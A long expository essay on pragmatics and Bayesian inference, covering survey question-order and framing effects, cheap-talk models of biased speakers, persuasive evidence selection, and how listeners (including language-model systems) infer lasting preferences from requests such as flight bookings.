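*The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) reports three experiments on when a general answer moves towards the specific answer before it and when it moves away. *Priming and communication* reports on 360 undergraduates who answered a question about dating and one about their lives overall. It concludes that Grice's norms govern whether people use what a question has brought to mind. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991), 100 people rated their relationship and their life as a whole. The ratings correlated at 0.67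 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second.

That result failed to replicate in a much larger test. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published studies in laboratories around the world, testing this one with 7,460 people. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original result. Earlier tasks in the session might have interfered, so the fairest comparison is among the 470 people who answered these questions before anything else. Their correlation was 0.41 in both orders. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, asking about the relationship first could have raised the correlation only from about 0.41 to 0.55.

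*Many Labs 2* reports no condition in which researchers announced the two questions together, so it did not test the explanation from Quantity directly. A joint announcement might still lead people to leave the relationship out. But the original claim involved both an effect and its reversal, and if the effect isn't there, there is much less to explain. The dinner example makes the idea plausible, but the evidence that survey respondents behave this way is now weak.

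### Half full and half empty

Logically equivalent wordings of a question can convey different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, studied pairs of descriptions such as "half full" and "half empty". These are logically equivalent because each is true exactly when the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to his decision from the speaker's choice between them.

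Sher and McKenzie describe the experiments in a later chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*. In one, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other, and then to set either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started out full. Afterwards they didn't know what the experiment was about. The phrase had revealed a reference point, the level against which the speaker judges the cup.

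Speakers do leave such clues. Other participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had only one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. By Bayes' rule, a listener who thinks the two dice equally likely and hears "black three out of six times" should be 70% sure that the die had one black side (83 out of 119). If he hears about the whites instead, he should be 21% sure.

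A speaker's choice of description can also imply a recommendation. Participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same proportion of successful projects in both cases, and then described its record. They were much more likely to give the success rate for the brilliant team and the failure rate for the hopeless one.

### Is it irrational to be swayed?

A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions lead to different decisions. People rate beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat", and they are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made these effects famous, argued that no theory of rational choice could allow them.

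Sher and McKenzie reply that the rule should apply only to descriptions that are information equivalent. If doctors tend to mention deaths when a treatment kills more people than usual, a patient who hears about deaths has some evidence of a higher risk and would be wrong to ignore it. This is a good reply for the beef and treatment examples, but it doesn't excuse every framing effect, because someone still has to show that speakers choose the wording for reasons that would justify the listener's decision.

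Nobody has quite shown that leaked information explains the answers to Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most choose the certain one. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths (400 will certainly die, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will), most choose the gamble. Sher and McKenzie found a hint that the wording leaks information here. Of the people who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But their participants described each programme separately, whereas the original problem describes both in the same terms, so a speaker who talks about lives saved throughout is not clearly recommending either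 programme.

Another suggestion is that listeners fill in what "200 people will be saved" leaves out. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, cite a 1995 study by Anton Kühberger in which the effect vanished when participants read that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. DeKay (2024) found that with complete descriptions the effect was about half its usual size, and still significant in the two larger of three samples. A follow-up, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), replicates and extends that work. Incomplete wording therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

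If listeners reason about the speaker's choice of words, the framing effect should disappear when the speaker had no choice. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people, reported in *From preference shifts to information leaks*. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame weakened the effect only occasionally, while making the speaker a competitor weakened it consistently.

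The second result shows that people care who is talking, but a listener might discount everything a rival says without considering her wording. The first result is a better test of the theory, and it supports the theory only moderately well.

Better support comes from differences between people. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. They also tested whether participants could tell what a speaker who chose such a sentence believed. In the first experiment, with 597 people, those who picked the standard group as naturally better at maths had scored 80% on this test, and the others 70%. The relationship held after controlling for several other abilities, including reflective thinking.

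People can understand an implicature without believing it, as some participants appear to have done. Among those who did not mention these sentences as an influence on their judgment, 77% thought boys were naturally better when boys were the standard, and 35% did when girls were. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%. In a second experiment, about groups with no such stereotype, mentioning the sentences did not make this difference.

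### Did they have an answer beforehand?

Inattention is a poor explanation of these results, although many respondents don't pay attention and the interpretation above assumes that they do. Someone who picks a rung without reading anything will land in the lower half equally often whichever numbers are on the ladder, so careless respondents would have shrunk the gap between 34% and 13%. In the study of girls and boys, people who were better at interpreting the sentences were also more likely to be swayed by them.

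A more serious rival explanation is that questions work by bringing things to mind, without any reasoning about the researcher. "Lean" may just make people think of good things about beef. This would explain why the framing effect often survived when the speaker had no choice of words. It explains the half-empty cup less well, because once both glasses have water in them, "empty" doesn't obviously bring one to mind more than the other. Both processes are probably at work, in proportions that vary by question.

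Survey respondents may not have an answer until they are asked. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people judge how satisfied they are with their lives on the spot, from whatever comes to mind, rather than by looking up a stable inner state, so the context can change their answers a good deal.

For life satisfaction, this now looks overstated. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* used surveys that repeated the same question within a single interview and over as long as four years. Topics raised during the interview had only small effects on the later answer. Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, points out that the large context effects come from a few studies by Schwarz and Strack, and that other researchers have found much weaker ones. The size of these effects may also depend on who is answering. Saeki, Oishi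 and colleagues, in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the best parts of their lives, particularly when they had rated the separate parts first.

The idea of constructed preferences is more convincing when people are asked about a new bus route or an unfamiliar treatment than when they are asked about their own lives. They have had years to form a view of their lives, but may have no view on the route or the treatment. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. If she would pay $15 for it under one description but not under another, neither answer conflicts with anything she wants, and neither shows that she had always valued the hat above or below $15.

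Such differences often don't bother participants. McKenzie and colleagues had people rate beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% rated the two descriptions differently. When the researchers put the descriptions side by side and explained that they differed just in wording, only 15% of participants changed their ratings. After the researchers presented arguments for and against treating the descriptions alike, 2% did. These results make it hard to dismiss the different ratings as slips that people would correct if they noticed them, though they don't prove that the ratings were reasonable, since people can be comfortable with a mistake.

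Answering can also create a lasting preference. People who choose between two snacks they had rated about equally tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards. Some of that change may be an illusion, because first ratings are imprecise and the choice may reveal a slight existing preference. An analyst who has only the second rating cannot tell whether the question uncovered the preference or helped create it.

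### What to write down

An analyst who reads a survey answer is in the position of L1, and needs to know what the respondent was responding to:

$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{answer}, \text{question}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{preference}, \text{question}) \times P(\text{preference})$$

The question appears on both sides, and it includes more than its wording. Suppose a city asks residents how satisfied they are with the buses, and the data file records only "satisfaction: 5". The analyst can't do much with this. In the German survey, someone on the middle rung had placed himself above 14% of respondents if it was numbered 5, and above only 4% if it was numbered 0. She needs to have kept:

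- the exact wording, every label, and the numbers as people saw them (or a note that they heard the question by telephone and saw no numbers);
- the questions that came before, and any introduction they shared;
- the other answers on offer, including whether people could say that they had no opinion;
- who was asking, and what respondents thought the answers were for, since some will shade their answers to get more buses.

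If she can still change the survey, she should randomly assign people to different versions. That will show how much the answers depend on the version, but not which version is right. Averaging the results from the two German ladders would put about 23% of people in the middle or below, but that figure would be hard to interpret because some of them would have been reporting a lack of success and others a failure.

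## “I need a bigger budget”: speakers whose interests differ from the listener's

Some speakers want the listener to believe whatever serves the speaker's own interests. A resident who overstates her complaints to get more buses, for example, isn't helping the city find out what she thinks. This conflicts with Grice's Cooperative Principle, which assumes that speakers contribute what the conversation requires. Even Ann, who softened her verdict on Bob's poem, did so partly for his sake.

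Suppose an employee knows how much money her project needs and her manager does not. The right budget could be anything from nothing to $1 million, with every figure equally likely. They agree that a more expensive project should get more money, but she always wants $50,000 more than the right figure. When she says "I need a bigger budget", how much can her manager learn about what the project needs?

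### Why he can't believe an exact figure

Economists call this kind of conversation cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by speaking and the listener can't check what she says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information can get through.

Suppose the right budget is $400,000, so she wants $450,000. If the manager believed exact figures, she would ask for $450,000. If he knew this and subtracted $50,000 from every request, she would do better to ask for $500,000. However much he subtracts, she has a reason to add $50,000 more, so exact figures can't stay believable.

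Vague statements can be credible. Suppose the project needs between $0 and $1 million, and the employee wants $50,000 more than it needs. She can say only that she needs "a little" or "a lot", and the manager grants the middle of the range he thinks she means. If the dividing line were $500,000, he would grant $250,000 or $750,000. An employee whose project needs $490,000 would like $540,000, which is closer to $750,000, so she would falsely say "a lot". If the line is $400,000, he grants $200,000 or $700,000. An employee exactly on the line would like $450,000, which is halfway between the two grants. Anyone below the line therefore prefers the smaller grant and anyone above it prefers the larger one, so no one gains by lying.

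With more than two messages, each range has to be longer than the one below it by $4b$, where $b$ is the employee's bias, as a 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. If two neighbouring ranges were equally long, their midpoints would be equally far from the boundary between them, and an employee on the boundary would choose the higher one. To make her indifferent, the average of the two midpoints has to rise by $b$. With the lower range fixed, the upper midpoint therefore has to rise by $2b$, and the top of the upper range by $4b$.

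Here $4b$ is $200,000, which allows three messages:

| Right budget | What she says | What he grants |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $133,000 | "A little" | $67,000 |
| $133,000 to $467,000 | "A fair amount" | $300,000 |
| $467,000 to $1 million | "A lot" | $733,000 |

A fourth is impossible. Even if the first range had no length at all, the other three would take up $200,000, $400,000 and $600,000, which is more than the whole million. In general, measuring budgets in millions, $N$ ranges starting with length $\ell$ have to satisfy

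$$N\ell + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

and since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ messages are possible only if $b < 1/(2N(N-1))$. Two messages need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12 and four need one below 1/24. Hers is 1/20.

The number of messages falls quickly as the bias grows. The last column gives the manager's typical error, which is the square root of his average squared error. (The model assumes quadratic losses, so missing by twice as much is four times as bad.)

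| Extra money she wants | Most messages possible | Range covered by the highest one | His typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | $263,000 | $57,000 |
| $40,000 | 4 | $490,000 | $115,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | $533,000 | $126,000 |
| $120,000 | 2 | $740,000 | $188,000 |
| $250,000 or more | 1 | $1 million | $289,000 |

In the last row, she says the same thing whatever she needs, and he ignores it. Economists call this outcome babbling. It is possible at any level of bias, because she has no reason to choose her words carefully if he isn't listening. Sobel and Crawford show that, before she learns the right figure, both would prefer the outcome with the most messages, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

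Her bias also hurts her. If the manager could trust her to give the exact figure, she would always get $50,000 less than she wants. With three vague messages, the amount she gets typically differs from what she wants by $136,000. She would be willing to promise honesty, but he knows that she would break the promise as soon as she learned the figure.

### People say more than the theory allows

As the theory predicts, people in laboratory experiments pass on less information as their interests diverge, but they often pass on more than predicted. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews these experiments and then puts eight language models in the employee's position. Without coaching, the models generally reported the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise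 their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

This is what an RSA speaker would do. If S1 expects L0 to believe her figure, she does best by adding $50,000 to the true one. L1 understands this and subtracts $50,000 to recover the truth. RSA models usually stop at L1. A speaker who expected L1's correction would add $100,000, and Crawford and Sobel's result describes how much information she can still convey when both sides keep reasoning about each other without limit. People who reason for only a step or two would therefore reveal more than the theory allows, which may partly explain the laboratory results.

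Vaguer messages would have reduced the language models' reward, because their listener was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages, and it corrected for the exaggeration. Four of the models, all built to reason before answering, could often state the correct ranges when told how many there should be, but the other four never did. The experiment therefore shows that some models can produce the strategic answer, but not what they would do when it increased their reward.

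### Adding persuasion to RSA

The employee in the cheap-talk model can say anything. More often a speaker has some true evidence and chooses which part of it to show. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model this by adding a persuasive aim to the RSA speaker:

$$U(u) = \log L_0(w \mid u) + \beta \log L_0(w^* \mid u)$$

Here $w$ is the truth, $w^*$ is what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and $\beta$ is how much she cares about persuading him. At $\beta = 0$, she only wants to inform him.

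Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that the current budget is too small or adequate. The employee has accounts for three months and shows him one. Each month has these chances of turning out as follows:

| | Large overspend | Small overspend | No overspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget too small | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Budget adequate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

She shows him a month with a small overspend. If he had picked that month himself, he would raise the probability that the budget is too small from 50% to 60%, because small overspends are somewhat more common when the budget is too small. But she picked it, and if she always shows the month that best supports her request, neither of the other two had a large overspend. The best month she can show has a small overspend in 11.7% of cases when the budget is too small and 38.6% when it is adequate, so the probability that it is too small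 drops from 50% to 23%.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how strongly he thinks she wants to persuade him. All the accounts are genuine, so the model treats them as equally informative and only the persuasive term affects her choice. With α = 1:

| Weight on persuasion (β) | Probability that the budget is too small |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| Very large | 0.23 |

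Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, in which modest support for a claim makes people believe it less. Believing the claim less can be right for a listener who knows that the speaker chose the evidence, though many psychologists have treated the effect as a mistake. The effect doesn't require a speaker who is trying to persuade. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that weak evidence can count against a hypothesis for a perfectly rational reader if journals publish results selectively.

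The same reasoning strengthens the implicature in the letter about Mr. X if the committee assumes his teacher wants him to get the job.

### The Stick Contest

Barnett and colleagues tested the model with a game. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge has to decide whether they are longer or shorter than five inches on average. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this.

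The researchers recruited 804 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who finished the task and passed the attention checks. Participants first saw an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. They then acted as judges, saw one stick from a new set, and rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The weakest evidence was a six-inch stick from the "longer" contestant or a four-inch stick from the other.

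About two-thirds of the participants (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. The weak evidence backfired with this group, whose average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, well below the neutral 50. The other 238 had expected a weaker one, and their average was 50.1.

This difference is good evidence that the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker. It is less clear that the second group took the evidence literally, as the model predicts. If all lengths were equally likely, a literal judge who saw a six-inch stick should have moved to a little under 60, but this group didn't move at all. Some may have thought that a clever contestant would hold back the best stick to seem less biased. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured people's expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such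 as how hard they were trying.

The version of RSA that used each person's expectations fitted the judgments better than models without any social reasoning. Its advantage was modest, though, and the researchers didn't include those expectations in the best competing model. In that model, people treat any evidence below some minimum strength as a point against the claim. A version with a different minimum for each group might have fitted the judgments about as well.

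### The veiled bribe

The employee might also hint at the request by asking, "Is there any flexibility in next year's numbers?" If the manager is annoyed, the employee can claim it was only a question. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee explain such hints with the example of a driver who has run a red light and wants to bribe the police officer. He can keep quiet, offer a bribe openly, or say something like "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here."

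With some invented prices, a ticket costs $200, the bribe is $50, and an arrest for bribery would cost the driver $5,000:

| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost if half are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers a bribe plainly | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 | $200 | $125 |

A plain offer is worse than silence if more than about 3% of officers are honest, but the hint is better than silence as long as any officers are corrupt.

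A veiled bribe can be the driver's best choice only if honest and corrupt officers react differently to the same words. Both may be sure that the driver is offering a bribe, but the honest officer would have to prove it in court, and some innocent drivers say similar things. If both kinds of officer became steadily more likely to act as the words became plainer, and at the same rate, the driver's best choice would always be silence or a plain offer.

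Diners also hint when they want to bribe a maître d' for a table, although they wouldn't be arrested for offering openly. Pinker and colleagues think they hint to avoid awkwardness, because an open offer treats someone who is in charge of the tables as a trading partner. They also argue that a hint can help even when it fools nobody, because denial has to be possible but not plausible. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both know what he was asking. But she may wonder whether he thinks she missed it, and he may wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal, so they can carry on as friends. After an explicit proposition, each would know that the other knew, and so on without end.

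That last part is a hypothesis, and their paper lists predictions that would test it. *Communication and deniability* points out that some denials are much more convincing than others. Grice's cancellability test establishes only that a driver can deny the bribe without contradicting himself, not whether anyone will believe him.

### Do the maxims still matter?

Pinker and colleagues criticise Grice for treating conversation as pure cooperation. The driver's hint isn't meant to help an honest officer enforce the law.

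A Gricean can reply that the hint wouldn't work without the maxims. The driver doesn't mention money when he says "Take care of it here." The officer understands him because he assumes that the remark is relevant to the ticket and asks himself why the driver would put it that way. Pinker accepts part of this in *Evolutionary social psychology of off record indirect speech acts*, where he says that he is building on Grice's theory but that it needs supplementing. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) makes a similar point about cross-examination. Even hostile witnesses usually talk as though they were following the maxims, because otherwise nobody would understand or believe them. But if a lawyer asks whether a witness is taking any medication, "yes" and "no" both sound cooperative, and a listener can't tell from the maxims which answer serves the witness's purposes.

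The reply successfully explains how listeners work out what a speaker means. The manager understands "I need $700,000," but to judge whether he should believe it, he also has to know what she wants.

People seem to be better at the second question when the speaker states her claim openly. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that people weigh advice in light of the adviser's incentives, roughly as a Bayesian extension of RSA predicts. It also cites work suggesting that they do not guard against speakers who exploit the listener's pragmatic inferences. A manager who would question the claim "my team is overworked" may accept it without noticing if he infers it himself from a remark about the lights being on at midnight.

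### Telling a candid request from a strategic one

Suppose a company has 200 employees. Half are candid and ask for more money only if they need it, and the other half are strategic and always ask. Half of each group needs more. The manager gets 150 requests, 50 from candid employees and 100 from strategic ones, and 100 of the 150 come from people who need the money. A request therefore raises the probability of need from 50% to 67%, but it also makes it more likely that the person asking is strategic. The 50 employees who say they have enough are all candid, so their statements are true. Statements that would hurt the speaker's interests if believed are better evidence than statements that would help them.

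He can also consider what she could have shown him but didn't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. The three months of accounts are an example of the second, and he can ask for the other two. If she doesn't share them, that should count against her only if she has them.

A speaker may also lose something by lying. An employee who has to account for the money at the end of the year, or who will be back with another request, has more reason to be accurate than one who is about to leave. The manager could create such a loss himself by offering the extra $50,000 only if she gives up something she values, such as a post she had hoped to fill. He could then tell from her answer how much she wants the money, but not whether the project needs it.

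People can misstate their preferences as well as their needs. An employee who cares only about her budget might claim to care just as much about a new job title, and then "give up" the title in return for the money. If her manager treated her words as a reward function, he would weight the two equally and think the deal was fair. But he shouldn't assume that every misstatement is clever. According to *Bargaining with shared information*, even sophisticated bargainers tend to misjudge how others will behave and use strategies that are far from optimal, including in single-issue negotiations where the best strategy is fairly easy to calculate.

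The manager will often learn more by asking the employee about something on which their interests align. If he fixes the total first and then asks how to divide it between two of her projects, she has no reason to mislead him, provided she cares about both equally. A candid employee would give the same answer as a strategic one, so he doesn't need to know which kind she is. If he subtracts $50,000 from every request, he will correct the strategic employee's exaggeration but leave the candid employee $50,000 short, which gives the candid employee a reason to exaggerate next year.

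## “I'd like the JetBlue flight”: inferring lasting preferences from one request

A traveller and the agent who books her flights want the same thing, so he doesn't need to correct for exaggeration. He still has to work out what she will want next time. Suppose she looks at today's list and says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." He now knows which flight to book, and he may also have learned that she likes JetBlue, which would help him choose for her when the list is different.

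In the blue-square game, a listener who picked the right object had learned everything the speaker wanted to convey, but the travel agent can book the right flight and still be wrong about why the customer wanted it. Lin and colleagues, whose eight-weight reward function for flights appeared earlier, modelled a listener who tries to infer both the flight and the customer's reasons for wanting it.

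### Three readings of one request

Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive one on the list. Once the agent knows which flight she means, he could ignore her words and ask what sort of traveller would choose it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, and instead looks for reward functions that would explain observed behaviour. The agent can conclude that she likes JetBlue, or expensive flights, or both, but he can't tell which from her choice.

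He could instead ignore the flight itself and consider only her words. She mentioned the airline, so she probably cares about it, but "JetBlue" may just have been a convenient way to identify the flight.

Lin and colleagues' listener uses both. The traveller could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't, which suggests that the airline mattered more to her than the fare. She might even prefer cheap flights and have put up with this price to fly with JetBlue. Their modelled speaker chooses words partly to get the right flight booked and partly to describe what she likes:

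$$S_1(u \mid \theta, F) = \lambda\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, F) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is her list of weights, $F$ is the set of flights on offer, and λ is how much she cares about today's booking rather than later ones. (Lin and colleagues write it as α and call it her "nearsightedness".) The second term is the probability that someone with her tastes would describe them in these words, whatever is on the list. The first term depends on the list:

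$$p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, F) = \sum_f p_{\text{refer}}(u \mid f, F)\, p_{\text{opt}}(f \mid \theta, F)$$

She wants flight $f$ with probability $p_{\text{opt}}$, which is higher for flights with a higher reward. She would use these words for that flight with probability $p_{\text{refer}}$, which is higher for words that would lead a literal listener to pick that flight. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule as before, and his conclusion about her weights becomes his prior for the next request.

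Setting λ to 1 gives inverse reinforcement learning, and setting it to 0 gives the reading from words alone.

Adding probabilities like this treats each request as serving one aim or the other. The politeness model added utilities instead, so Ann had to weigh all her aims every time she spoke. The mixture has the advantage of allowing for requests that don't identify a particular flight. For example, a traveller who says only that she hates American has described her tastes, even if two other airlines are still possible.

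### The JetBlue example in numbers

Suppose half of all travellers care only about flying with JetBlue, and half care only about taking an expensive flight, perhaps because they associate a high fare with comfort. One flight is both, so it suits everyone, and either "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight" identifies it. A traveller who only wants to identify the flight uses the two phrases equally often, while one who is describing her tastes names the feature she cares about with probability 0.8.

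If there are 200 such travellers, 100 of each kind, and λ is 0.5, then 50 of the 100 who care about JetBlue are only identifying the flight, and 25 of them say "the JetBlue flight". The other 50 are describing their tastes, and 40 of them say it, which makes 65 in total. By the same reasoning, 25 plus 10, or 35, of the travellers who care about expensive flights say it. So 65 of the 100 travellers who say "the JetBlue flight" care about JetBlue, and when the agent hears the phrase, the probability that the traveller cares about JetBlue rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

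| Reading | λ | Says "JetBlue" if she cares about JetBlue | Says "JetBlue" if she cares about expensive flights | Probability that she cares about JetBlue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen flight alone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Words alone | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An agent who went by words alone would be overconfident about these travellers, because half of them weren't describing their tastes at all.

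The other flights on the list also affect what the agent can infer. If a Delta flight cost almost as much, "the expensive flight" could mean either one. A traveller who only wanted to identify the JetBlue flight would then name the airline two-thirds of the time, and the agent's probability would be 0.63 instead of 0.65. If the list instead had a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta one, the two kinds of traveller would pick different flights, so the agent could tell which kind she is from her choice alone.

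### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues collected requests with a game called FlightPref. They paired people on Mechanical Turk and gave one person in each pair, the customer, random values for the eight weights. The other person played an assistant who couldn't see the weights. In the first of six rounds, the customer described the best of three flights. In each later round the pair saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, asking lost 20 and a wrong guess lost 100. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

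The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some apply only to the current list of flights ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others are general ("anything but american"). Many are partly specific and partly general, such as "one stop that is short".

To estimate how likely each kind of customer was to make each request, the researchers trained neural networks built on BERT, an early language model. Like any RSA model, theirs needed a list of alternatives, meaning other things the speaker could have said. They used the short requests in their training data, leaving out those with digits. This is a practical way to get alternatives, at least where many people have made similar requests.

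They tested the model on 91 held-out games. After each request, the model updated its estimate of the customer's weights and used that estimate to pick the best flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Listener | Correct on unseen flights |
|---|---|
| Chosen flight alone | 52.8% |
| Words alone | 57.8% |
| Both, with λ = 0.5 | 59.1% |
| Whichever single source does better each time | 62.9% |

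The combined listener did significantly better than either single-source listener. For comparison, a listener given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and no information about the other five, would score 60.2%.

The words clearly contain information about preferences that the choice of flight does not. The case for adding the flight to the words is weaker, since it gained only 1.3 points on average, but the flights became more valuable with each round. Customers tended to repeat the same strong preferences, so their words were most valuable early on, while each new choice gave some evidence about all eight weights. After five or six requests, the combined listener's lead over words alone was statistically significant.

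The table also slightly understates how well the inverse reinforcement learning listener performs, because that listener had to infer the chosen flight from the customer's words, using a network that was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds in which the network picked the wrong flight, the combined listener's lead over words alone after six requests grew from two points to six. A booking site could avoid these mistakes by letting customers click on the flight they want.

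Lin and colleagues also tested two variants of the words-alone listener that inferred preferences directly from the words, without calculating how likely each kind of customer was to choose those words. The variants scored 53.6% and 52.7%, compared with 57.8% for the original, so modelling the speaker added about four or five points. This is better evidence for the Gricean part of the model than the 1.3 points gained by adding the flight.

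### When to trust the words

The 62.9% in the table comes from a listener who, after each request, switches to whichever source gives the higher score. No real listener could do this, because it requires knowing the right answers. Some of the gain is also luck, because the better of two noisy scores is higher on average than either one, even if nothing in the request shows which to trust. The figure isn't a strict ceiling either, since a good combination of the two sources could beat both. But it suggests that using λ = 0.5 for every request wastes some information.

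Some requests call for a different λ. One customer said that, given the choice, she would never fly with Delta or American, and then described her feelings about stopovers. Inferring her preferences from the words alone worked much better in that case. For "the cheaper the better", using the choice of flight alone worked better. The phrase covers only one of the eight weights, although it sounds like a general preference, and the choice of flight gives some evidence about the rest.

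The hardest cases are requests like "i like the cheap jetblue flight". The customer may like JetBlue, or she may want a good flight that happens to be the only JetBlue one. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance, λ, to suit the utterance or what the listener knows about the user. A traveller who expects the agent to book many more flights for her has more reason to describe her tastes, so λ should probably depend on that expectation too.

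### Assigned tastes and successful games

The researchers assigned randomly weighted preferences to the customers in FlightPref, so a customer was as likely to want a high fare as a low one. Most real travellers prefer to pay less, and a listener who knew this about them would start with a better prior. The game's instructions also told customers to hope that the assistant would eventually book flights without their help, which encouraged them to describe their tastes, whereas a traveller in a hurry might only identify the flight.

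A linear reward function, which only adds up weighted features, can't represent someone who minds a stop on a short trip but not on a long one.

The 91 test games were the highest-scoring ones, in which the customer and assistant had understood each other best. The requests in these games were probably clearer than average, so the listeners might do worse with ordinary requests.

### Language models that learn what a user likes

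Recent systems handle much freer language than BERT could, but most don't explicitly model why the user chose her words, and some don't use her words at all. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave language models a simpler version of the flight task that showed them only which flight a simulated user chose. Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the user's choices among new flights with 45% accuracy after one round and 51% after five, while an exact Bayesian calculation improved from 58% to 81%. Training a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to imitate the Bayesian guesses raised its final score from 37% to 76%, compared with only 61% when it was trained on the right answers.

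The imitation may extend beyond the recommendations to the model's internal computation. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) could read estimates of the user's weights from the middle layers of the trained Gemma model. When they altered these estimates, the model's recommendations changed partly to match.

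Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who stated their own preferences and then chose flights. Their choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and every system, including the exact Bayesian one, predicted these choices less accurately than those of the simulated users. This suggests that accuracy in FlightPref, where the researchers defined the right answer, is also higher than it would be with travellers' own preferences.

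Other systems learn by asking. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, by Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), describes CLIPR, which asks a user questions and turns her answers into written rules. It asks for clarification if its accuracy drops unexpectedly, and accepts a new rule only if its past decisions would have been at least as accurate with that rule. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose the preferred option in 84% of familiar kitchen scenarios, compared with 70% for a system that kept the conversation without writing rules. In unfamiliar scenarios, the two did about equally well.

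CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable and has no model of the speaker, and its rules can lose part of what a speaker meant. One user said that she was on a diet but liked sweet things, so she preferred fruit to chips. CLIPR's rule was to prefer healthier snacks over indulgent ones. This leaves out her liking for sweet things, so she would have no reason to expect fruit rather than carrot sticks.

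Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, keep a changing list of goals the user may have. In one version of their system, a language model compares pairs of goal sets and judges which is more likely given the conversation. That judgment may well reflect the user's choice of words, but the method never calculates how likely the user was to choose them.

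*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel to the three readings. It compares a simulated cooking robot that used only a person's stated wishes ("something sweet and healthy") with one that used only her actions and one that used both. With a small language model, the correct recipe was among the robot's top three guesses 87% of the time with either source alone and 98% with both. The robots also differed in how far they planned ahead, so the extra source may not explain the whole gain. The system scores how relevant each goal or action is to the person's words, rather than how likely she was to choose those words.

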